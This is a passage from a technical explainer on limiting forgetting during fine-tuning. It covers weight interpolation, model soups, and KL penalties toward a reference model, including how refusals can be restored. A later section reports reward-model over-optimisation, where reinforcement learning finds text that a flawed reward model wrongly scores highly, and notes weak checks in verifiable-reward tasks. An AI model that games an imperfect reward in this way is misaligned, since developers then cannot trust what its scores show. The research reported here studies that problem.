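A developer who uses L2-SP or EWC has to choose the strength of the penalty before training. If the fine-tuned model has forgotten too much, the developer must raise the strength and train again. Weight averaging lets the developer make this choice after training. In weight interpolation, the developer fine-tunes in the usual way and then averages the new weights with the reference model's. A model soup instead averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Of the two, only interpolation reliably moves a model back towards its reference.

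### What interpolation offers

If θ₀ are the reference weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the interpolated weights are

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1 .$$

The mixing weight *t* runs from 0, which gives the reference model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. A model parameter that fine-tuning moved from 2 to 3 becomes 2.4 at *t* = 0.4.

Interpolation doesn't change the training loss, so it can follow any fine-tuning method, and a developer can apply it to a model that somebody else trained. It produces a single network of the original size, which takes no more compute to run than the reference model. Trying a new value of *t* takes one pass of arithmetic over the weights instead of another training run. A developer can make ten candidates from one run, test each on the new task and on older abilities, and keep the one with the best balance.

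A partial retreat can also be a good bargain. The weight distance shrinks in proportion to *t*, but the change in outputs shrinks faster. With *d* = θ₁ − θ₀, the local approximation behind EWC gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{interpolated})\approx t^2\cdot\tfrac12\,d^{\top}F\,d .$$

Suppose the new task's loss follows a parabola along the line between the models, with its minimum at θ₁. The interpolated model then keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − *t*)² of the improvement. At *t* = 0.5 it has 75% of the improvement with 25% of the KL divergence, and at *t* = 0.7 it has 91% with 49%. Real fine-tuning may go well beyond the range where these formulas are accurate, but they show that the last part of the line tends to add most of the divergence and little of the improvement.

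The drawback of interpolation is that it scales every change by the same factor *t*, so *t* = 0.5 halves both useful and harmful changes. In contrast, L2-SP mainly limits the changes that help the new task least, and EWC limits those that most affect outputs on the old prompts.

### Interpolation on image classifiers

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, named the method WiSE-FT and tested it mainly on CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without fine-tuning by comparing it with candidate captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet and then interpolated. They also tested each model on five datasets that show the same kinds of objects as ImageNet in other forms, including sketches, sculptures and unusual scenes.

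| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Interpolated, *t* = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Interpolated, best *t* for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

Fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 on the other datasets. The halfway model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. The last row slightly overstates performance because it uses the value of *t* that scored best on the test, but a fixed *t* of 0.5 did almost as well. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when a developer has no reason to prefer another value.

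They also tried six more pairs of datasets, including satellite pictures from different regions and frames from videos. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, interpolation at 0.5 gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points on unfamiliar data and lost at most 0.3 points on data like the model's training data. It also raised accuracy on the new task in all seven datasets they checked, for example from 91.6% to 93.3% on car models and from 81.9% to 84.6% on textures.

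Ordinary fine-tuning was sensitive to its settings in a way that a developer could easily miss by looking only at ImageNet accuracy. Two learning rates, one ten times the other, gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on the other datasets varied by as much as 8 points. Wortsman and colleagues varied several such settings, as well as the strength of an L2-SP penalty, but no choice matched the best models on the interpolation line. The only method that did was another form of averaging, which kept a running average of the weights during training. L2-SP is more selective in principle, but it did not do better than interpolation here.

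These experiments measure forgetting narrowly because the five extra datasets contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet. They test whether CLIP still recognises a lemon in a sketch, for example, but not whether it has kept unrelated skills.

### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that works much worse than either. The small network from earlier, which multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, gives the same output as a rescaled copy with weights 20 and 0.3. Their average has weights 11 and 1.65, so it turns an input of 1 into 18.15 instead of 6.

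Swapping hidden units causes the same problem. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals *x*. The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the function, but averaging the original and swapped weights sets every weight to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

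Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. A rise above the loss one would expect from the two ends is a barrier:

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le t\le1}\Big[L(\theta_t)-(1-t)L(\theta_0)-tL(\theta_1)\Big].$$

The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which examined pairs of networks that started from the same random weights but saw the training data in different orders. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recount in *Model soups* that averaging such a pair on ImageNet gave a network no better than guessing. If the two networks shared part of their training before separating, averaging them did not reduce accuracy. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) describes the shared part as the first epochs, or passes through the data. Pretraining is a very long shared beginning, and earlier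 experiments had found that averaging two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gives a model at least as accurate as either.

A common start helps because fine-tuning then makes fairly small changes to units that already have settled roles. If fine-tuning moves the small network's weights from 2 and 3 to 2.2 and 3.3, its output rises from 6 to 7.26. The midpoint weights, 2.1 and 3.15, give 6.615, almost exactly the average of the two outputs, 6.63. For a smooth network, the mismatch between averaging weights and averaging outputs grows roughly with the square of the distance between the models:

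$$f(\theta_t)-\big[(1-t)f(\theta_0)+tf(\theta_1)\big]\approx-\frac{t(1-t)}{2}\,\frac{d^2f(\theta_t)}{dt^2}.$$

If only the last layer changes, the output scores are linear in the trained weights and the mismatch is zero.

Interpolation therefore approximates an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their scores, but it requires running only one model. This also helps explain how the averaged model can outperform both of the models it combines. In the CLIP experiments that fine-tuned only the last layer, the two models made different mistakes, and each tended to be more confident where it was more accurate. The fine-tuned model had the larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, and the original CLIP had the larger gap on most of the other datasets. When the two disagreed, the averaged model tended to follow the better one.

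Fine-tuning models from the same starting point does not guarantee a low-loss path between them. In the *Model soups* experiments, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, too high for that kind of fine-tuning, took models far from the start and left a high barrier between them. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that two models with such a barrier between them (that is, without linear mode connectivity) are mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they reach their answers in different ways. Models joined by a low-loss path on ImageNet may still differ in important ways on other inputs, so each interpolated model needs its own tests.

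### How to make a model soup

Developers usually fine-tune many times with different settings, keep the model that scores best on validation data, and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging them instead. A uniform soup of *k* models is the plain average

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i .$$

One bad model can spoil this, so their main method is the greedy soup:

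1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out validation data, best first.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Add the next model and average all the ingredients. Keep the addition if validation accuracy is at least as high as before, and otherwise remove it.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

By construction, the greedy soup scores at least as well on the validation data as the best single model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, training length and other settings at random. The greedy soup included five of the resulting models.

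| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble that runs every model | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The uniform soup lost accuracy on ImageNet because it included the poor runs. The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble, which here needs 72 times as much computation per image. With a much larger image model, the greedy soup combined 14 of 58 runs and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the run with the best validation score.

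Model soups gave smaller gains on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and T5, 32 times each on four classification tasks. The greedy soup improved T5 slightly on all four. It improved BERT by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and did not improve it on the other two. Unlike ensembles, soups also did not make the models' stated confidence more accurate.

To explain when a soup should match an ensemble, they compared the losses of the two for a pair of models. Leaving out a calibration constant, the difference is approximately

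$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{t(1-t)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{dt^2}+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta f)\big]\right).$$

The first term in the brackets favours the soup when the loss curves upwards along the line, as it does across a valley. The second term always favours the ensemble. It measures how unevenly the two models' scores differ across the possible answers, weighting each answer by the probability the soup gives it. It is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. The formula predicted the measured differences well once the researchers excluded the highest learning rate.

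### Why a soup is not an anchor

Nothing in the soup formula refers to the reference model. Suppose each run ends at θ₀ + *s* + *r_i*, where *s* is the change that all the runs share and *r_i* is peculiar to run *i*. Averaging *k* runs gives

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\theta_0+s+\frac1k\sum_i r_i .$$

Suppose each of *k* fine-tuned models differs from the reference by a shared change *s* plus a change specific to its run. If the run-specific changes all have length ‖*r*‖ and are orthogonal to one another and to *s*, the squared distance between the soup and the reference is ‖*s*‖² + ‖*r*‖²/*k*. Averaging therefore keeps the shared change in full and reduces the squared length of the run-specific part by a factor of *k*.

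For example, suppose ten runs each move a distance of 10 from the reference, at angles of 60 degrees to one another. Then ‖*s*‖² and ‖*r*‖² are both 50. The soup lies √55 ≈ 7.4 from the reference, and averaging more runs could not bring it closer than 7.1. Interpolating the soup halfway back to the reference would reduce the distance to 3.7. Adding the reference model as an eleventh ingredient would multiply the distance by 10/11, reducing it only to 6.7.

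For a developer worried about forgetting, the problem is often the change that all the runs share. If the training data rewards flattery, every run may learn to flatter, and averaging their weights will not remove that habit. Averaging is more likely to cancel a quirk that came from the random order of the data in one run. This account fits the CLIP experiments, where pairs of runs gained more from averaging when their weight changes were closer to perpendicular.

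A greedy soup would also be unlikely to include the reference model, because the selection rule depends only on accuracy on the new task. Wortsman and colleagues included the starting model among the candidates in one of their searches, and its accuracy on that task was far from the best. The two kinds of averaging combine well. Their soups beat the models on any single run's interpolation line, and interpolating a soup back towards the starting model gave further gains on the five other datasets.

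In another experiment, the researchers averaged the weights of the reference model, the original CLIP, with those of six copies, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset. On CIFAR-100, which none of these models had trained on, the average scored 6.4 points higher than the original CLIP. Including the original CLIP also anchors the soup to it, though weakly if all seven models have equal weight.

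### Evidence from language models

Researchers have averaged language model weights between stages of sequential training and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have also used averaging to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened.

In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained language models on Dolly, a collection of instructions with answers. They trained with no penalty, with a penalty on the size of the weights, and with L2-SP, then averaged the weights of the penalised models with those of the pretrained ones. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

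| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on weight size | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| L2-SP | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on weight size, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| L2-SP, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29, although it moved the models back towards versions that had never seen the instructions. The smallest gains could be noise on a test of 80 questions, but noise is less likely to explain gains in all six comparisons. The comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of averaging, because they do not include an averaged version of the model trained without a penalty. On Llama-3-8B, averaging also gave a better trade-off between MT-Bench and two tests of general knowledge and common sense, especially with *t* above 0.5.

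Why would moving back improve the very skill that fine-tuning taught? Hao and colleagues explain it as a balance between bias and variance, which a single weight can illustrate. Suppose the reference value is a distance *b* from the ideal value for the new task. Fine-tuning on a limited, noisy dataset hits the ideal value on average, but with a random error of variance σ². The expected squared error of the interpolated weight is

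$$(1-t)^2b^2+t^2\sigma^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad t=\frac{b^2}{b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With *b* = 2 and σ = 1, the reference has an error of 4 and the fine-tuned weight has an error of 1. Interpolating between them at *t* = 0.8 lowers the error to 0.8. Whenever there is noise, moving the fine-tuned weight part of the way back toward the reference reduces the error.

A penalty during training can produce the same retreat, so this argument alone does not favour averaging. For linear regression with many more parameters than examples, a theorem by Hao and colleagues guarantees that averaging improves the new task only if the L2-SP penalty is weaker than a certain strength. At exactly that strength, their formula gives a best mixing weight of 1, which means no averaging. Averaging still reduces the combined error on the old and new tasks at that strength and somewhat beyond it. The theory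 therefore supports averaging most clearly as a way to reduce forgetting and to correct for a penalty that was too weak.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, studied whether fine-tuning goes too far by scoring models interpolated between the fine-tuned and original weights. They trained models on mathematics or medicine, and measured general ability as the average of three tests covering instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. Ordinary full fine-tuning raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B from 35.3% to 50.6% but lowered its general score from 47.0% to 34.2%. The final supervised fine-tuned model was often past the best balance between the trained task and general ability, and moving back toward the original weights recovered general ability while keeping much of the gain on the task.

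A checkpoint from halfway through training is a different model from the average of the starting and final weights, so stopping training early may not give the same result as interpolation. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by plotting checkpoints saved during training against interpolated models. They found that the curves bent in opposite directions and concluded that early stopping could not reach the best trade-off.

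For LoRA, interpolation means scaling the product *BA*, for instance by multiplying each factor by √*t*. Averaging the factors of two LoRA models separately can give a different result from averaging their products. If *B* and *A* are both 1 in one model and both −1 in the other, the average product is 1, but the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0.

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which rotates the weight matrices, needs a different path. The straight-line midpoint between two arrows at right angles is about 30% shorter than either, so it is not a rotation of them. Huang and colleagues instead reduced the angle of rotation. They also tried scaling each layer separately, because OFT had changed the later layers much more than the early ones. One version of this scales every layer down to match the one that changed least, without searching for the best mixing weight. These are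 their results for Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on mathematics:

| Model | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| OFT, final | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| OFT, rotation scaled with a coefficient of 0.4 | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| LoRA, final | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| LoRA, scaled by layer | 44.9% | 43.1% |

Both rewound models beat the final ones on both measures, although each result comes from a single training run. For OFT, straight-line averaging did worse than shrinking the rotation, scoring 43.9% on each measure at *t* = 0.3, against 45.8% and 48.6%. However, the straight-line mathematics score stayed between 43.9% and 44.6% from *t* = 0.1 to 0.9, which is strange for a path that starts at 35.3% and ends at 46.9%. The size of the advantage from shrinking the rotation is therefore uncertain.

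Overshoot also appeared after long reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained a LoRA model for 500 steps and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. Interpolating to *t* = 0.3 raised the share of problems solved from 73.8% to 75.3% and the general ability score from 43.3% to 48.1%. They picked *t* after seeing the scores, so the gain is somewhat larger than a developer should expect on new problems.

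Long training also causes a problem when developers merge experts, which are models fine-tuned from the same starting model on different tasks. Training each expert until its own score peaks can make the merged model worse, in both vision and language models and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Late in training, a few difficult examples dominate the updates, and the expert memorises them. These late updates interfere with each other when the experts are merged, and the merged model loses much of what the experts memorised. Stopping each expert early, at a point that depends on its task, produces a better merged model. This is consistent with the finding in *PEFT-Arena*, where early stopping was used instead of averaging, not before it.

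## Penalising changes to the outputs with KL divergence

A KL penalty compares the outputs of the model being trained with those of the reference model and adds the difference to the training loss. It does not directly limit the weights, which can change as much as the new task requires, provided the model's outputs on a chosen set of prompts stay nearly the same.

### The case for an output penalty

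Users see only a model's answers, so a developer who wants to preserve its behaviour has good reason to penalise changes in those answers. Weight penalties do this indirectly. They can be as large when changes to two weights offset each other, leaving the output almost unchanged, as when a change alters the output. An output penalty would be close to zero in the first case and would reflect the full change in the second.

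A KL penalty also compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with the original model's at every training step, so unlike EWC, it doesn't rely on an approximation that fails when the weights move far from where they started.

A third advantage is that KL divergence, measured in nats, means the same thing for any kind of model. A developer can compare the KL of a LoRA run with that of a full fine-tuning run, or use a reference model with a different architecture, as long as it shares a vocabulary with the fine-tuned model. A weight penalty can only be computed between two networks with matching parameters.

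All of this holds only for the prompts on which the developer measures the divergence. On other prompts, the penalty preserves a behaviour only if its effect happens to generalise to them.

### The penalised objectives

For supervised fine-tuning, the penalised loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{new}}\big[\ln p(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

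The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the new examples. In the second, *p*₀ is the reference model, *p* is the model being trained, *R* is the set of anchor prompts and β is the strength of the penalty. Some developers use reverse KL instead.

Up to a constant, forward KL equals the ordinary fine-tuning loss on answers sampled from the reference model. The penalty is therefore a form of replay that uses the reference model's answers in place of the missing old data.

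If the anchor prompts are also the training prompts, the two terms compete. For each prompt, the loss is lowest at a weighted average of the supplied answers *q* and the reference model's answers:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)+\beta\,p_0(y\mid x)}{1+\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, the training data always contains B, and β is 0.5. The model should then give B with probability (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.7. If the penalty is instead computed on prompts outside the training data, it need not compete with the training loss, and a flexible enough network could learn the new task completely while keeping the penalty at zero.

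In reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the reward *r* minus a reverse KL penalty:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This objective has an exact optimum. For a single prompt, define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

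Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β ln *p*\*(*y*) − β ln *p*₀(*y*) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this for the reward cancels the *p*₀ terms:

$$J=\sum_y p(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\Big]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on *p*, and the KL divergence is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*. So *p*\* is the best possible model. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

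Take the same two answers again, with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A, and β = 0.5. The factor for B is *e*² ≈ 7.39, so the unnormalised values are 0.9 and 0.739, and B ends with probability 0.739/1.639 ≈ 0.45. The reverse KL is

$$0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.1}+0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.9}\approx0.41\text{ nats}.$$

The objective is then about 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 0.25. Staying at the reference model would score 0.10. Always answering B would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × 2.30, for a total of −0.15. Other values of β give different compromises:

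| β | Probability of B at the optimum | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

An answer that the reference model never gives stays at probability zero, however high its reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. If B comes in two equally correct versions, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, any positive β preserves the 9:1 ratio at the optimum. With β = 0, every split between them scores the same, including one that never produces the common version. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then doesn't depend on the starting model, which allows forgetting.

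Even a very small β therefore matters in theory. At β = 0.001, a value some recent recipes use, the optimum is practically the reference model restricted to its correct answers. But real training runs stop long before they reach any optimum, and a penalty this small may be too weak to influence them much.

### What each direction penalises

The gradients of forward and reverse KL show how strongly each one pulls the model back when it loses an old behaviour or gains a new one. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit of token *a* is

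$$\text{forward: }\;p(a)-p_0(a),\qquad\text{reverse: }\;p(a)\Big[\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\Big].$$

If we model refusing and complying as two tokens, and fine-tuning has cut the refusal rate from 90% to 0.1%, forward KL pulls the refusal logit back up with a gradient of magnitude 0.899, compared with only 0.009 for reverse KL. The reverse KL gradient is multiplied by *p*(*a*), the fine-tuned model's probability of the behaviour, so it shrinks as the behaviour disappears, which makes reverse KL poor at recovering behaviour the model has already lost.

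For new behaviour, by contrast, reverse KL pushes back harder than forward KL. If the reference model complies once in a million times and the fine-tuned model complies half the time, the gradient pushing down the compliance logit is about 3.5 under reverse KL and 0.5 under forward KL. The forward gradient never exceeds 1 for any token, while the reverse gradient has no upper limit.

Experiments on which direction of KL trains more reliably come mostly from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that forward KL kept working at larger learning rates while reverse KL deteriorated. Reverse KL also became unstable without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. These results fit the gradients above. But *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found the opposite when the student learned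 from text it had generated. Forward KL broke down after about 50 steps, and the student's score on a mathematics competition fell towards zero, while reverse KL remained stable.

These results may not carry over to anchoring. A student usually starts far from its teacher, but an anchored model starts at its reference, and near the reference the two directions of KL divergence are almost equal. The choice of direction should matter most when the penalty is weak enough to let the model move far away.

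The direction of the penalty is also separate from the text on which the developer measures it, as *RL Starts before RL* (2026) makes explicit. A program can compute forward or reverse KL for the next token at any point in an answer, regardless of which model wrote the preceding text.

### Computing the divergence for long answers

The divergence between two distributions over whole answers splits into a sum over tokens:

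$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position *t*. A program samples an answer from the model, runs both models over it, and compares their next-token probabilities at each position. The comparison can cover the full vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, or use only the probabilities of the token that the model actually sampled.

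The version that needs less computation uses one of three estimators that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, described in 2020. All three use *r*, the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the current model's. In the earlier refusal example, the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5, so the true reverse KL is 0.511 nats.

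| Estimator | Value after a refusal | Value after compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 = −ln *r* | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| K2 = ½(ln *r*)² | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| K3 = *r* − 1 − ln *r* | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

K1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is often negative, although a KL divergence never is. *MDPO* (2025) warns that subtracting K1 inside the objective may reward the model for an apparent negative divergence. K3 adds *r* − 1, which averages zero, so it is also correct on average. It is never negative and usually varies less than K1. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) explains that K2 is close to the true value only when the two models are similar.

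A good estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes which answers the model samples, but a program that adds an estimator to the loss differentiates only the estimator's formula, not this effect on sampling. With K1, this leaves only the gradient of ln *p*, which averages to zero by the identity behind the Fisher derivation. The penalty then adds noise to training without pulling the model towards the reference model.

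*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators of KL divergence, K1 and K3, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on competition mathematics. Each estimator was either included in the loss or subtracted from the reward. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every strength tested. K1 in the reward, the only one of the four combinations with the correct gradient, trained stably and gave the best results on both the trained task and other subjects.

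K3 in the loss was also stable, though its gradient isn't that of reverse KL. Since the sampled tokens come from *p*, the factor *r* = *p*₀/*p* converts the average into one over the reference model's tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla\mathrm{K3}\big]=-\sum_y p\,\frac{p_0}{p}\,\nabla\ln p=-\sum_y p_0\,\nabla\ln p=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p).$$

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. At each token, its standard penalty pulls on the model as forward KL would. Many developers who describe their penalty as reverse KL are therefore training with a different penalty, and the same penalty weight β can have quite different effects in two programs.

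*KDRL* (2025) notes that K2 is a biased estimate but gives the correct gradient for a token when placed in the loss. But penalising each token separately misses part of the divergence over the whole answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that an early token changes the text that follows, and therefore the divergence at later positions. Subtracting K1 from the reward accounts for this, because the training algorithm then credits each token with its later consequences.

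Computing the KL divergence over the full vocabulary removes the noise from sampling single tokens, but not the noise from sampling whole answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) observes that developers with access to both models already have the full distributions, so single-token estimates discard information. Keeping only the reference model's most likely tokens, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, is a compromise that uses fewer computing resources than the full vocabulary.

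Most of the extra memory and computation that a KL penalty requires goes to running the reference model. A 7-billion-parameter reference model occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. LoRA makes a second copy unnecessary because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition, called an adapter. The program runs the text once with the adapter on and once with it off, and the second pass gives the reference model's probabilities.

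The second pass, through the reference model, needs no gradients, so it takes roughly a third as much computation as an ordinary training step on the same text. Separate anchor prompts take more computation, since the model being trained must process them too. If the anchor text is fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so the reference model has to run at every step too.

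### Choosing the prompts

The simplest choice is to use the new task's own prompts, which requires no extra data. Li and Hoiem (2016) did this for image classifiers in *Learning without Forgetting*. Before training, they ran every new image through the original network and recorded its outputs for the old task. They then added a new output layer, trained it briefly with the other weights frozen, and trained the whole network to predict the new labels while reproducing the recorded outputs.

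The method works with new images because the network's outputs for them are informative about the old classes. A photograph of an unfamiliar bird may get small probabilities for several birds the network knows. To give these small values more weight, Li and Hoiem took the square root of every probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Performance on the old task fell more when the new images looked less like the old ones.

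This limitation of new-task prompts is greater for a language model. Its output probabilities on tax questions reflect some general knowledge of language, but they reveal little about how it responds to a request for help with a crime. If the new task requires different answers to the tax questions, the penalty also opposes the change the developer wants, as in the weighted average above. Penalties in reinforcement learning usually have the same limitation, because the program measures the KL on the answers it already samples for the new task.

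A developer who has some old examples can use stored-logit replay, which saves each example along with the model's outputs for it. The output penalty that Benjamin and colleagues tested on shuffled digits is one example. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) stored examples and logits throughout training and penalised the squared difference between the old and new logits. This penalty is similar to a KL penalty but not equivalent, because adding 5 to every logit produces a large squared difference while leaving all the probabilities unchanged.

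Storing a language model's logits takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, a 1,000-token answer needs 200 megabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes saving the internal state that feeds the final layer and recomputing the logits from it when needed. A state of 4,096 numbers would take about 8 kilobytes per token instead of 200.

Generic text, such as web pages or ordinary chat requests, covers many more abilities than the new task does and rarely conflicts with it. But the few prompts that involve a rare language or a dangerous request add little to the average KL divergence. Web pages are also rarely written as conversations, so a model could keep its predictions on them while changing how it answers users.

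A small set of alignment examples addresses that problem. The developer collects perhaps a few hundred harmful requests, borderline requests and questions about values, and penalises changes in the model's answers to them. Every example concerns behaviour worth protecting, and the developer can give this set its own β. But the set may be too small to represent the behaviour, and the model might learn to preserve its answers only for these particular wordings.

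It also matters which model writes the answers to the prompts. If the reference model writes them all, nearly all the answers to harmful requests will be refusals, and the penalty will rarely compare the two models partway through an answer that has begun to comply. Sampling from the model being trained covers such answers once they become common, but covers fewer refusals as they disappear. A developer could reasonably use answers from both models, and combine alignment examples with generic prompts.

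### How the RL penalty developed

The penalty began in optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) applied it in *Sequence Tutor* to a network that generates melodies. They trained the network on existing music and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of composition. The KL penalty kept the network close to what it had learned from real melodies.

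Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their reward came from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. As Lambert recounts, they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\Big).$$

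If the KL is 50% above the target, the error is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Repeated adjustments bring the KL back towards the target, so runs with different random seeds end at a similar KL and are easier to compare. Later developers mostly returned to a small fixed β.

In this setting, the penalty mainly guarded against errors in the reward. A reward model, which predicts human preferences, is least reliable on unusual text, and reinforcement learning tends to find text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller ones trained to imitate it. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

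A KL penalty did not prevent this over-optimisation. At a given KL, it raised the score from the imitation but not the score from the large model, so it worked much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings, but it suggests that the amount of KL matters more for over-optimisation than whether a penalty or early stopping limits it.

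### Which recent recipes keep the penalty

Much recent reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Lambert argues that these rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty. The argument depends on good checks, and an AI judge found the checks too weak in 76.4% of the 14,601 original tasks in *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. *Tmax* repaired or removed most of the flawed tasks and trained with β = 0.

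Lambert, who worked on Tmax, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final 9-billion-parameter model, trained without the penalty, also improved on competition mathematics, which was not part of its training, so omitting the penalty does not always cause a visible loss elsewhere. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a much larger model whose developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use no KL penalty and no reference model. *DARO* (2025) also drops the term, citing earlier findings that it is useless or even harmful with verifiable rewards.

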